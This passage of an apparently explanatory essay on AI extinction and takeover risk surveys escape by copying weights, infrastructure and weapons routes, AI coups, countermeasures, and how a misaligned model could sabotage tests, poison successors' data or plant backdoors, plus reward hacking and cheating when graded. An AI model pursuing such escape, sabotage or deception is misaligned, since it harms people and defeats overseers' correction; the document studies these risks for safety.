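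Chin also models a sudden loss of control, in which a superintelligent AI creates biological weapons, builds drones and kills everyone. Chin takes these steps from a work of fiction. Chin explains that people who warn of a sudden takeover seldom describe the physical steps, because they think disaster follows by default once a misaligned superintelligence exists. As a result, the scenario closest to the strong reading of the single-stage claim has the least detailed model.

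*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses a longer chain. A hazardous process has to affect the real world, spread widely, outlast people's attempts to stop it and grow into a catastrophe for civilisation. Attempts at preservation or recovery then have to fail. The chain then ends in extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or the permanent loss of human influence over the future. Each step needs its own evidence, so proof that an AI can break into a power company doesn't prove that the damage would spread. Neither work estimates probabilities. They help identify the barriers but can't show whether those barriers would hold.

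### Surviving outside the developer's computers

To escape, a model would have to copy its weights out of the company's computers, find other machines powerful enough to run them, and keep those machines running without anyone noticing. The best time to stop it is at the start, while the company still owns every computer involved and can watch for large data transfers. Later, a cloud provider might notice that someone is using its chips without paying, but by then there may be copies elsewhere. As Vox points out, models like Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, and an AI trying to avoid a shutdown would quickly copy itself to any other servers it could reach.

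*Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* explains why a misaligned AI might escape even if it could stay where it is and help build its successor. An AI that wants its goals to survive in the next model has its own alignment problem, which it must solve in secret. If it decides that this is too risky, escape may be its better option. Direct harm could therefore become more likely, compared with harm through successors, if alignment turns out to be hard.

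The escape would be irreversible in the same way as the release of a model's weights. But a hidden copy does no harm while it is inactive, and it wouldn't obviously gain by waiting. It would have to run on whatever computing power it could steal or buy, while the companies trained stronger models that could help look for it. It would be most dangerous if it could act before those models arrived, or if they were also misaligned.

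### Damaging infrastructure

To damage a power grid or water system, an AI would need the skill to break in and a connection to the equipment that does the physical work. The damage would also have to spread faster than engineers could isolate it. Operators can make such an attack much harder by keeping critical controls off the public internet and ensuring staff can run the equipment by hand. AI agents have already broken into outside systems, including Hugging Face, but disabling a grid would be much harder than taking data from a website.

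Chin's precedent is Stuxnet, the malicious software that reportedly ruined about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. It may have set back Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran went on enriching uranium. People can likewise repair most damage to infrastructure if they have the parts, money and time. The permanent harm is the deaths that occur while hospitals have no power or towns have no clean water.

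A misaligned system could also cause permanent harm if a government blamed the wrong attacker for its actions. *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise that RAND, an American research organisation, ran about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants played the officials who advise the US president on national security. They learned only in the second turn, about a week later in the game, that the attack came from uncontrolled AI agents, which were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure with no known motive. Identifying the attacker emerged as a key need because the international response depended on it. In a real crisis, a government that spent that week blaming a rival state could start a war that the AI had not planned.

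An AI would also have a practical reason not to cause a blackout, because the blackout would cut power to any local data centre the AI relies on. Threatening a blackout would be more useful to it than causing one.

A separate RAND paper expresses hope that engineers can design practical safeguards for US critical infrastructure, even against a superintelligence. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* points out that this would be valuable because defences that worked at the point of attack would stop both a misaligned system and a criminal or hostile state using a perfectly obedient one. Nobody can test such defences against a superintelligence yet, so relying on them raises the problem of the first critical try.

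### Weapons that kill on a mass scale

The most detailed work on this route is a 2025 RAND study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Its lead author, the physical scientist Michael Vermeer, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because they thought people were too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they didn't count catastrophes that left any survivors.

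RAND's report "On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence" examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the climate. It found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, even if it could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. The explosions could not reach everyone, the fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs did, and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all farmland.

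The RAND team was more worried about disease. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But the team thought engineered pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone they reached. The main obstacle to extinction is that isolated communities would cut themselves off, and the AI would have to kill them some other way. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length, the team could neither establish that this was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out.

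The third case came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The team called this a true extinction threat but could not see clearly how AI would be instrumental in causing it. Production on that scale would also have to escape international monitoring, so people would have a much better chance to intervene than they would in a fast-moving epidemic.

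From these cases the team drew up four things that an AI would need in order to wipe out humanity:

1. It has extinction as an objective.
2. It controls the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants.
3. It can persuade people to help, and hide what it is doing for long enough.
4. It can keep going without people to maintain it.

They concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail. They also thought developers might plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

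*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, objects that a superintelligence need not limit itself to the three methods that human researchers thought of. One commenter answered that even a superintelligence would have a limited set of tools, and asked for an example of a method RAND had missed, which the reply doesn't give. Three cases can't rule out a fourth, but a method nobody can describe is weak evidence that one exists. Considering the three cases separately may also understate the danger, because an AI could combine them. RAND's report says that a disease might not need to kill more than 99% of people if nuclear strikes then hit the places where the survivors lived, and that a small surviving population would be far more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

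Harm can be irreversible without causing extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines existential disasters as those from which humanity never regains its potential, and catastrophic ones as those that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow an eventual recovery. The Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, was catastrophic in this sense. The deaths were permanent, though the survivors' descendants rebuilt. A nuclear war set off by an AI could easily be worse, and RAND's team expected such a war to be cataclysmic.

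Two of RAND's four requirements become much weaker if the harm only has to be irreversible. The AI doesn't need to want extinction, because mass death could be a means to some other goal or a side effect of pursuing it. It doesn't need to outlive its victims either. The remaining barriers are getting access to weapons and needing human help. RAND's team took seriously two ways an AI might get around them in the nuclear case, by deceiving people authorised to use the weapons or by gaining unauthorised control of nuclear systems. Governments can do much to block both by keeping AI out of launch decisions and checking warnings of an attack against independent evidence.

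### Can an AI do without people?

An AI needs electricity, cooling, replacement chips and many people to provide them. RAND's team expected that if an AI used drones to spread a disease, the infrastructure that keeps it running would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died. At present, the same would happen in any scenario in which most of humanity dies. An AI that reasons well and wants to keep existing therefore has a strong motive to keep people alive.

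Robots could weaken this protection. In a separate paper, RAND warns that millions of robots may one day be "a software update away" from giving a hostile AI a body. But a robot that can carry boxes can't run a chip factory, and the machines would have to mine materials and build and repair everything they depended on, including one another. An AI might last a few months on stored parts without robots that could do all this. How long it needed to last would depend on its goal.

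An AI's dependence on people for maintenance gives no protection if the AI doesn't care about its own survival or miscalculates. It also gives little protection if the AI wants to rule, since it could have the people it rules maintain it.

### Taking political or military power

The Existential Risk Observatory's main complaint is that RAND studied the wrong danger. Those who take power seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. In 1940 the Netherlands, which had a population of 9 million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. On these figures, killing about 0.01% of the population was enough to gain control of the rest. An AI that had gained control of humanity could then cause extinction, if it wanted to, by any means and over any length of time.

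The reply is right that conquest is easier than extermination, but the Rotterdam figure makes it look too easy. The Dutch surrendered because a German army was already in their country and could have done to other cities what was done to Rotterdam. An AI would need a substitute for that army. The Observatory suggests that it could manipulate people's beliefs through the media, or take money from banks and cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people to do what it needed. Some people would surely take the money, but it is much less certain that enough of them would keep working for the AI once they knew what they were working for.

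Chin compares a sudden AI takeover to the coup in Chile on 11 September 1973, when the armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende and ended 46 years of democratic rule. Allende's coalition had raised its share of the vote from 36% to 44% six months earlier, but this support couldn't protect him once the armed forces stopped obeying. The state had already put the officers in command of its forces. By the same logic, an AI could seize power most easily where governments had already put it in charge of weapons, communications or other essential functions.

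The matching barrier is to divide authority, so that no single system can use force or shut out everyone else without the agreement of people who are free to refuse. To overpower the whole world by itself, one system would need the unilateral kind of decisive strategic advantage. In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) include an "AGI coup" among eight possible futures, in which development is centralised and both the United States and its adversaries lose their power. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.) They tested the eight futures in 26 interviews but chose them for the size of their effects, not their likelihood, so the list is not evidence that such a coup is probable.

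If a coup succeeded, people would lose power and, with it, the means to correct the mistake. That loss could be permanent under an AI, even though people have regained power from human rulers. The dictatorship in Chile ended after 17 years and the occupation of the Netherlands after five, but Chileans could vote against their ruler and the Dutch had allies with armies. Human rulers also grow old, and they depend on soldiers and officials who may one day refuse an order. An AI would not age, and if machines also did the work of its soldiers and officials, it would not depend on people who could refuse.

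### Recovering control after an escape

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice if an AI had already spread around the world and was about to do something catastrophic. It covers three options with global reach and leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to one data centre.

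The most drastic method is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse that can burn out electronics on the ground, but only over a fairly small area. Covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Even then it might not work, because ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, and windowless metal walls cut it to a tenth of its strength. Nobody can know how much equipment would survive without trying it.

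As a side effect, the pulses could wreck the power grids and communications that people would need to fight the AI, and they might hurt humanity more than they hurt the AI. The operation would also look to other nuclear powers like the start of a nuclear war.

A second option is to shut down the internet so that the AI's copies can't spread or coordinate, but engineers designed the internet to have few central points of failure. Disabling the system that finds routes between networks would require control of most of the world's largest network operators, many of which are probably outside the United States. Disabling the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses would be more practical, because nine of the twelve organisations that run its top-level servers have their headquarters in the United States. However, the directory exists for people's convenience, and an AI could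 use the numerical addresses directly.

Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder still, because there are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Any shutdown would disrupt banking, public safety and the control of essential services, and it would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every infected machine, and organise that work without the internet.

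Vermeer's third option is to fight the rogue AI with other software. One version, which he calls "digital vermin", would copy itself from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. The other, a "hunter/killer" AI, would find the rogue AI's copies and delete them. The defenders' own AI could help most here, because the hunter could have whole data centres to itself while the rogue AI would have to find computing power on scattered devices. But the hunter might need as much independence as the AI it is chasing, and then people could lose control of the hunter too.

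Vermeer judges that the available tools are unlikely to offer a reliable solution. He thinks software has a better chance than the other options but is still highly speculative. He also suggests combining several methods, with the nuclear option as a last resort. Countries that had planned and coordinated in advance could respond with faster and less destructive local measures, but he concludes that the lack of good remedies makes prevention essential. His verdict covers only the most extreme case, since people can cut the power if an AI has reached only a handful of known data centres.

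### What deleting the model would leave behind

People can delete only the copies of a misaligned model that they find, and failing to find more is weak evidence that none remain if the model is good at hiding. Even if they deleted every copy, anything the model had leaked, such as medical records or the design of a weapon, would stay in circulation, and any deaths it had caused would be permanent.

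Switching the model off can also do harm. Sienicki and Sienicki list human dependence among the reasons an off switch may not be enough, along with the difficulty of detection and systems that run in many places at once. If hospitals, banks and armies rely on copies of the same model, the person with the switch has to weigh the possible harm of leaving it on against the certain harm of turning it off. That person may well wait for better evidence, which would give a hidden AI the time it needs.

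Other losses are recoverable. Companies can restore records from backups, rebuild a damaged plant and change stolen passwords. How much of the damage from an attack is permanent therefore depends partly on preparations people make before they know which AI, if any, will be misaligned.

### How many ways of surviving have to fail?

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, approach the danger from the other side. These three philosophers ask how humanity might survive the next few thousand years, and they find four main ways:

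- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so powerful.
- Alignment: powerful AI exists, but its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity.
- Oversight: some powerful AI does have such a reason, but people reliably detect and disable it.

They treat these as four layers of protection. One is enough to save humanity, so destruction requires all four to fail. If T, C, A and O are the chances that each layer works, given that the layers before it have failed, then

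P(destruction) = (1 − T) × (1 − C) × (1 − A) × (1 − O)

"Destruction" here includes near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices about their lives. It excludes a world in which AI governs but leaves people a good deal of personal freedom. The philosophers work through several sets of estimates as illustrations, not forecasts.

| Outlook | Technical plateau works | Cultural plateau works | Alignment works | Oversight works | Humanity is destroyed |
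|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Because the formula multiplies, moderate disagreements about each layer become huge disagreements about the result. The pessimist's figure is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. Someone who gives each layer between a 5% and a 25% chance of working should put the risk between about 32% and 81%. (The philosophers give the lower figure as 24%, which is a slip, since 0.75⁴ is about 0.32.)

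They conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%, because each of the four ways of surviving faces serious problems and strong optimism about all of them is hard to justify. Even someone who is 80% sure that AI will never become powerful enough to pose this risk must be at least 75% sure that alignment or oversight would work if it did, to keep the risk at 5% or below.

These figures cover every AI that anyone might build over thousands of years, along with some disasters that people cause on purpose, so they are not estimates for one stage. The risk from a single stage depends on which layers have already failed. If a model is powerful enough to destroy humanity, both plateaus have failed. If its goals also give it a reason to do so, alignment has failed too, and only oversight is left. The risk is then 10% for the strong optimist, 50% for the moderate one and 90% for the pessimist. Many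 misaligned models would never reach this point, because goals that nobody intended can still give a model no reason to destroy humanity.

The philosophers argue against oversight partly because most safety techniques rely on something fallible, such as a person who has to notice a warning, and small risks add up over thousands of years. A single stage lasts for months, which gives those risks little time to add up. Their other argument applies very well to a single stage. They expect safety measures and dangerous abilities to advance at uneven rates, so that from time to time a new ability appears before anyone has a defence against it. Oversight might work for nearly every generation of AI and still fail for the one that arrived in such a gap.

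They also point out that accidents can strengthen one of the other layers. They imagine an AI in 2030 that could destroy a small city, and a safety system that stops it. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody restricts the research, and ten years later a stronger AI gets past the same safety system and destroys humanity. If the first AI had destroyed the city, governments might have banned such research in time. Rather than let accidents happen, the philosophers would prefer that researchers make sure an accident or near miss leads to a ban on the dangerous work. A near miss would do far less harm than an accident, but even many deaths don't always lead to a ban. Air pollution kills about 7 million people a year, and governments have not systematically banned the devices that cause it.

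## Can one misaligned generation spoil the ones that follow?

AI models now do much of the work of building their successors, so a misaligned model could cause lasting harm by making later models misaligned too, even if it never attacked anything.

Pistillo and colleagues warn of a misalignment cycle. In this cycle, a company fails to notice that its model is misaligned and gives it research work. The model influences the training of its successor so that the successor is misaligned too, and it sabotages the tests that would have revealed the problem. The successor is more capable and looks safe, so the company trusts it with more of the research, and the cycle repeats. They think the danger could start to appear with today's agents, well before AI can build its successors without people, but they have not seen the cycle happen.

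Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives a milder version of the warning, which doesn't require a model to plot. Anthropic writes that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as they build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. It also thinks models could be aligned enough, and good enough at research, to find solutions that people have missed. It admits that it may be impossible to build the tools that would show which outcome is happening.

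### How much of the work AI already does

Claude's share of Anthropic's new code was in the low single digits before February 2025, passed 80% by May 2026, and is now more than 90%. Claude also led 26% of the company's research and development work in August. Pistillo and colleagues add that in more than 90% of Anthropic's work, AI now does at least large chunks of the task under close human direction. OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour.

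These figures are only a rough guide to how much a model could affect its successor. A model could have far more influence by writing a small amount of code for the system that scores a new model's answers during training than by writing nearly all of a company's code, if that code ran the billing system. The agents' role in training and testing is more worrying than the figures. They produce training data and rewards, build the situations in which companies test new models, and summarise the results, and people look at only a tiny fraction of this work.

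People still choose most of the research directions, and AI is less good at this. Anthropic picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down an unhelpful path, and asked various models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model in November 2025. But in another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. AI companies nonetheless expect to complete the handoff, with no people left in the process, in 2027 or 2028.

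### A model that shapes its successor on purpose

A fault can appear in two successive generations for several reasons, and the most alarming is that the first model deliberately put it into the second. Pistillo and colleagues list ways a model could do this. It could poison the data its successor learns from, or the examples that train a reward model (a separate model that scores answers during training). It could plant a backdoor, which is a hidden trigger that changes the successor's behaviour. It could also do poor work on alignment research, so that nobody finds a method that would make the successor safe.

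A misaligned agent would have more options if companies let it make decisions as well as carry them out. An agent in charge of research could favour designs that are hard to monitor, or approve safety experiments that waste computing power. Reviewers might find these choices harder to catch than a bad line of code, because there are respectable reasons for most research decisions.

Passing on a particular goal is difficult, however, because the misaligned model has to solve an alignment problem of its own, in secret. Sabotaging the tests is much easier, but that only stops people from correcting whatever goals the successor happens to have. Those goals might be useless to the first model, which would then have little reason to take the risk. So a deliberate cycle needs either a model that is better at alignment than its makers, or one with a goal that any misaligned successor would serve,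 such as weakening human oversight in general.

### Faults that travel in training data

A model can also pass on a fault by accident. If it writes the answers its successor learns to imitate, and those answers flatter the user, the successor will probably learn to flatter. If it scores the successor's work but overlooks certain errors, the successor can learn to exploit that. Developers can filter out bad examples they recognise, but some of what a model passes on may not be visible in the examples.

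In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a "student" model can pick up a trait from a "teacher" model by training on data the teacher produced, even when the data has nothing to do with the trait. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the study in 2026. They found that the effect depends on both models starting from the same base model, meaning the same weights before the extra training.

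Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on small models whose weights anyone can download. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They threw out every reply that contained anything except numbers and separators, and kept 10,000 examples. They then trained a student model on these examples without showing it the instruction about the animal. Finally, they asked the student 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal was, and collected 100 answers to each.

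The effect was sometimes very large, but only when the student had the same standing instruction in training and in the test. Chat models usually receive this short instruction before the user's first message, for example that the model is Qwen, a helpful assistant made by Alibaba Cloud. The table gives results for a teacher whose trait was a love of wolves. Each figure is the highest the student reached at any of the listed training settings. Before training, 8.9% of the model's answers mentioned a wolf.

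| Name in the instruction during training | Name in the instruction during the test | Answers that mention a wolf |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 50.4% |
| Qwen | ChatGPT | 19.9% |
| Qwen | No instruction | 13.1% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 97.9% |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 1.0% |

Subliminal learning also depended on how the student was trained. LoRA, a training method that needs fewer computing resources, keeps a model's original weights fixed and learns a small correction to add to them. A setting called the rank limits how complex the correction can be. Subliminal learning was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when the researchers updated all the weights instead. A preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank, and one family of models, Llama 3.1, showed no effect.

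Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way for models to pass on behaviour. If the result holds for the largest models, subliminal learning is unlikely to start a misalignment cycle, because a generation trained from scratch has a different base model and updates all its weights. But the question remains open for two reasons. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 using a training service whose methods OpenAI doesn't disclose, so outsiders can't check whether the same explanation applies there. A company may also build several versions of a model on one base, which would easily meet the condition about shared weights.

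Other researchers have found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned, and that diluting bad data with clean data doesn't reliably make it harmless. Inspecting the data is therefore not enough to show that a successor hasn't inherited misalignment.

### The same training, the same fault

Two generations can also share a fault that neither got from the other, because the company trained both in the same way.

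Reward hacking, which means cheating at a task to get a high score, is the best candidate. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that companies still report it in the documents they publish with their recent frontier models. These companies all use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the attempts that score well more likely. If some tasks are impossible to do honestly, cheating scores best on them, so training makes cheating more likely.

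Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes Anthropic's test of how far this kind of training could corrupt a model. Researchers trained a version of Claude, which they named Hacker Opus, on the worst training tasks they could find. It cheated freely on graded tasks. On other tests it behaved no worse than the ordinary model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. But it would do such things if the researchers told it that it was being graded and made the grader easy to see. Flawed tasks produced this behaviour without a misaligned predecessor trying to cause it.

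Training can also spread traits that nobody rewards. *Trait hitchhiking* happens when a trait tends to occur in the same attempts as something that does earn a reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses it with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how traits spread under natural selection. In its simplest form the equation is

change in the trait's share = Cov(trait, growth) ÷ average growth

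Here the trait is 1 if an attempt shows it and 0 if it doesn't, and growth is the factor by which training multiplies the attempt's frequency. "Cov" is the covariance, which measures how strongly the trait and growth vary together.

As a made-up example, suppose a fifth of a model's attempts sound overconfident, and these grow by a factor of 1.5 because they also tend to be correct, while the rest stay at 1. The covariance between overconfidence and growth is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08. Dividing this by the average growth of 1.1 gives a rise of about 7 percentage points in the share of overconfident attempts, to 27%. The study's simulation behaves the same way. It kept the rewards the same and varied only how closely the trait was linked to good work and how widely the model's attempts showed it. The trait spread when the link was positive and declined when it was negative. It could not spread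 if no attempt showed it at the start.

Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research want to turn this sort of analysis into a practical tool. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the separate pressures in training that make a trait more or less common. Developers could then remove the pressure that produces a bad trait, whereas at present they mostly have qualitative arguments about what causes it. The framework predicts that using the same computing power on more varied tasks will lead training to favour strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward for its own sake.

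*Physics of RL* reaches a similar result with a simple mathematical model. Reward-seeking, or working out what the grader will reward, helps on every task, while a trick that suits one kind of task helps only on that kind. In the model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still take over if training is varied enough. This is worrying because companies have good reasons to make training more varied with each generation.

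A single misaligned generation can be decisive for later harm if its successors inherit its fault, since an aligned model in its place would have had no such fault to pass on. If the training method causes the fault, a successor would probably have had it even if the earlier model had been aligned. The danger then doesn't come from one bad generation, though it may be just as great, or greater because the fault keeps coming back.

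Developers can address inherited faults by keeping a suspect model away from its successor's data, rewards and tests, but this won't fix a bad training method. To find the cause, they could train two small models with the same method, one using data and rewards from the suspect model and the other using those from a trusted source. A fault that appeared in both would point to the method.

The mechanisms can also combine. Training can't spread a trait that is completely absent, but a predecessor might supply a few examples of a behaviour the new model would never have tried, and ordinary training might then make it common. The original stage could then be decisive even though it contributed very little.

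### Does alignment correct itself or drift?

The successors discussed so far passively take on whatever faults their makers and their training give them. Christiano thinks that successors could improve by themselves if an early model is good enough. His argument, quoted at length in the critical essay *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, concerns *corrigible* models, which accept correction from people and help with it. Even if such a model has only a rough idea of what its overseer wants, it knows that the overseer would like the idea to be more accurate, so it will try to build a successor that understands the overseer better. Many different imperfect models would then improve towards the same point, and Christiano calls this range of models a basin of attraction. He compares the series of models to people walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small misstep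 does not matter because the slope leads back to the path.

The rival hypothesis is *alignment drift*, the gradual loss of alignment as AI systems work, learn from one another and build further systems. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes one way this might start within a single generation of AIs that aim for whatever gets them rewarded or kept in use. One copy might acquire a more ambitious long-term goal, by chance or because someone gave it an unusually ambitious task. It could then pass the goal to other copies through shared memory or notes, or through training that continues while they work. This only has to happen once. If each of 30,000 agents had a one-in-a-million chance per day of going wrong this way (an invented figure), it would happen about once a month.

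However, a goal that one copy adopts and spreads through notes does not automatically reach the next generation. The company can delete the notes, and a model trained from scratch won't learn from them unless the company includes them, or work based on them, in its training data. Other copies might also reject a strange new goal or report it.

The disagreement is about how much of the inherited error each generation removes. Suppose each handover adds an error of one unit in a random direction. If nothing removes the errors, they partly cancel out, but the typical distance from the target after 100 handovers is still ten units. If each generation removes half of the error it inherits, the typical distance never exceeds about 1.2 units. Christiano's ravine can therefore keep models on the path without being steep, provided it corrects the errors that matter, including those nobody can see.

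The critical essay argues that neither early testing nor a corrigible model's reports will reveal flaws that emerge only later. It compares the task to building a new kind of cargo ship that must survive a mid-ocean storm after ten years of wear, when the builder can test it only in a lake. Once the builder has fixed the leaks that show up there, more lake tests won't help with the difficult part, which is working out how the ocean differs from the lake. For AI, the ocean is the situation after a model has run several large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own goals. A corrigible model would gladly report a flaw it knew about, but it hasn't been in that situation either. Training against bad behaviour can also remove the behaviour without removing its cause, which leaves developers with less evidence of a problem that still exists.

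One commenter asked why a model could not notice problems as they arose and report them while it was still on the developers' side. People who lose their religion, for example, often do so in stages and have doubts long before they leave. The author accepted that some changes would be gradual enough for this, but expected most to be quick, because an AI that realises a habit is getting in its way may drop it at once. There is little evidence about how fast such a change would be. The commenter also thought the author was assuming that the model was never corrigible deep down. The author replied that this was closer to a conclusion than an assumption, because the tests do not rule out many kinds of flawed model.

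An economic model in *Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) suggests when each side would be right. In the model, a principal trains an agent with different preferences. The paper lists AI systems that build their successors as one application. The principal can train the agent in only some situations. The agent obeys its training there, and its preferences also shift to fit what it has been taught to do, which changes how it acts everywhere else. If the principal knows what preferences the agent could end up with, and full alignment is among them, an agent with flexible preferences is better because training can push it towards full alignment. The principal should even prescribe more than the ideal change, so that the agent's preferences move further.

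Without that knowledge, flexibility can do harm, because training may also push the agent's preferences the wrong way in situations the principal never checks. Gao and Wolitzky call this flexibility corrigibility, but Christiano uses the word somewhat differently, for a model that wants people to correct it rather than one that merely changes easily. An easily changed model would be a poor starting point for a long series of successors if nobody knew how it might change.

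OpenAI has evidence that good traits can spread too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness and corrigibility in realistic conversations. These conversations were a small share of the training, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, yet the model improved on 44 of 53 separate benchmarks, including tests of deception and reward hacking. The traits also persisted better when researchers tried to undo them with harmful training. That is encouraging for Christiano's view, because good traits would have to survive some bad data on the way to the next generation. But people trained this model, and the study did not test whether it would train another one well. Persistence would also be a disadvantage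 in a model that had learned the wrong traits.

Christiano's hope requires models that can do useful alignment research as well as models that want to. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open supervision problem of how well a weak model can train a strong one. A score of 0% meant that the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant that it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. The method did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen both the problem and the scoring method. The result shows that AI can make rapid progress on a safety problem with a clear score, which the critical essay already predicts.

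### An invented example with ten handovers

Whether AI development drifts or corrects itself depends partly on how often a handover introduces a fault and how often people or their tools remove one. The example below, including its numbers, is invented.

Suppose that when an aligned generation builds the next one, there is a 2% chance that the new generation is misaligned. Call this the fault rate, m. Suppose that people detect and correct a misaligned generation before it shapes the next with probability c, the repair rate. A corrected generation always produces an aligned successor, and an uncorrected one always produces another misaligned one. If x is the chance that the present generation is misaligned, the chance for the next generation is

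next x = x × (1 − c) + (1 − x) × m

The first term covers faults that nobody repaired and the second covers new ones. The same ten handovers could play out in many separate histories, each starting with an aligned model. With no repair, a history stays aligned only if all ten handovers go well. The chance of that is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, so 18% of histories end up misaligned. With a repair rate of 50%, only about 4% do.

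If people repair half of all faults at the first five handovers and none at the next five, the figure is 13%. The early repairs give very little protection against the faults left unrepaired later. Repair could stop midway like this if models became able to recognise the tests.

Over a long series, x settles at the level where new faults appear exactly as fast as people repair old ones. That gives m × (1 − x) = c × x, and therefore

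long-run x = m ÷ (m + c)

| Repair rate | Misaligned after ten handovers | Misaligned in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 100% |
| 2% | 17% | 50% |
| 10% | 12% | 17% |
| 50% | 4% | 4% |
| 90% | 2% | 2% |

A low repair rate makes little difference over ten handovers but a large one in the long run. Raising the rate from 50% to 90% helps much less than raising it from zero to 50%, because above 50% most misaligned generations are newly misaligned and did not inherit the problem from the generation before.

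The share of histories that contain a misaligned generation *at any point* matters more for the question of a single stage. That share is 18% whatever the repair rate, since repair comes only after a fault has appeared. Raising the repair rate from zero to 50% does reduce the average number of misaligned generations over the ten handovers, from about 1.04 to 0.35. But if one misaligned generation can do irreversible harm within months, correcting it before it builds a successor may be too late.

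The model also assumes a fixed repair rate, but the misalignment cycle depends on a misaligned generation lowering it. Suppose people have a single 50% chance of catching each new fault. If they miss it, the misaligned generation corrupts the tests so thoroughly that nobody ever catches the fault in its descendants. About 10% of histories are then misaligned after ten handovers, instead of 4%, and in the long run all of them are. A company in this position would still repair new faults at the same rate as before, and its record of successful repairs might look good.

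The probability model also leaves out causes that generations share. If people correct an AI's behaviour but keep the training method that produced it, the next generation has a more than 2% chance of having the same fault. The probability model also treats a habit of flattering users and a plan to take over the world as equally misaligned. And it leaves out the fact that later generations are more capable, so a fault in the tenth generation may do far more damage than one in the second.

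### How often do companies repair their models?

Nobody has published a repair rate for frontier models, but companies do seem to fix some faults. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* covers a test by the security company Gray Swan, which gave AI agents 25 scenarios in which they could cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1% of the time. Models from several other companies had rates above 10%. Training therefore doesn't have to produce reward hacking at a high rate, even if most companies still use much the same methods.

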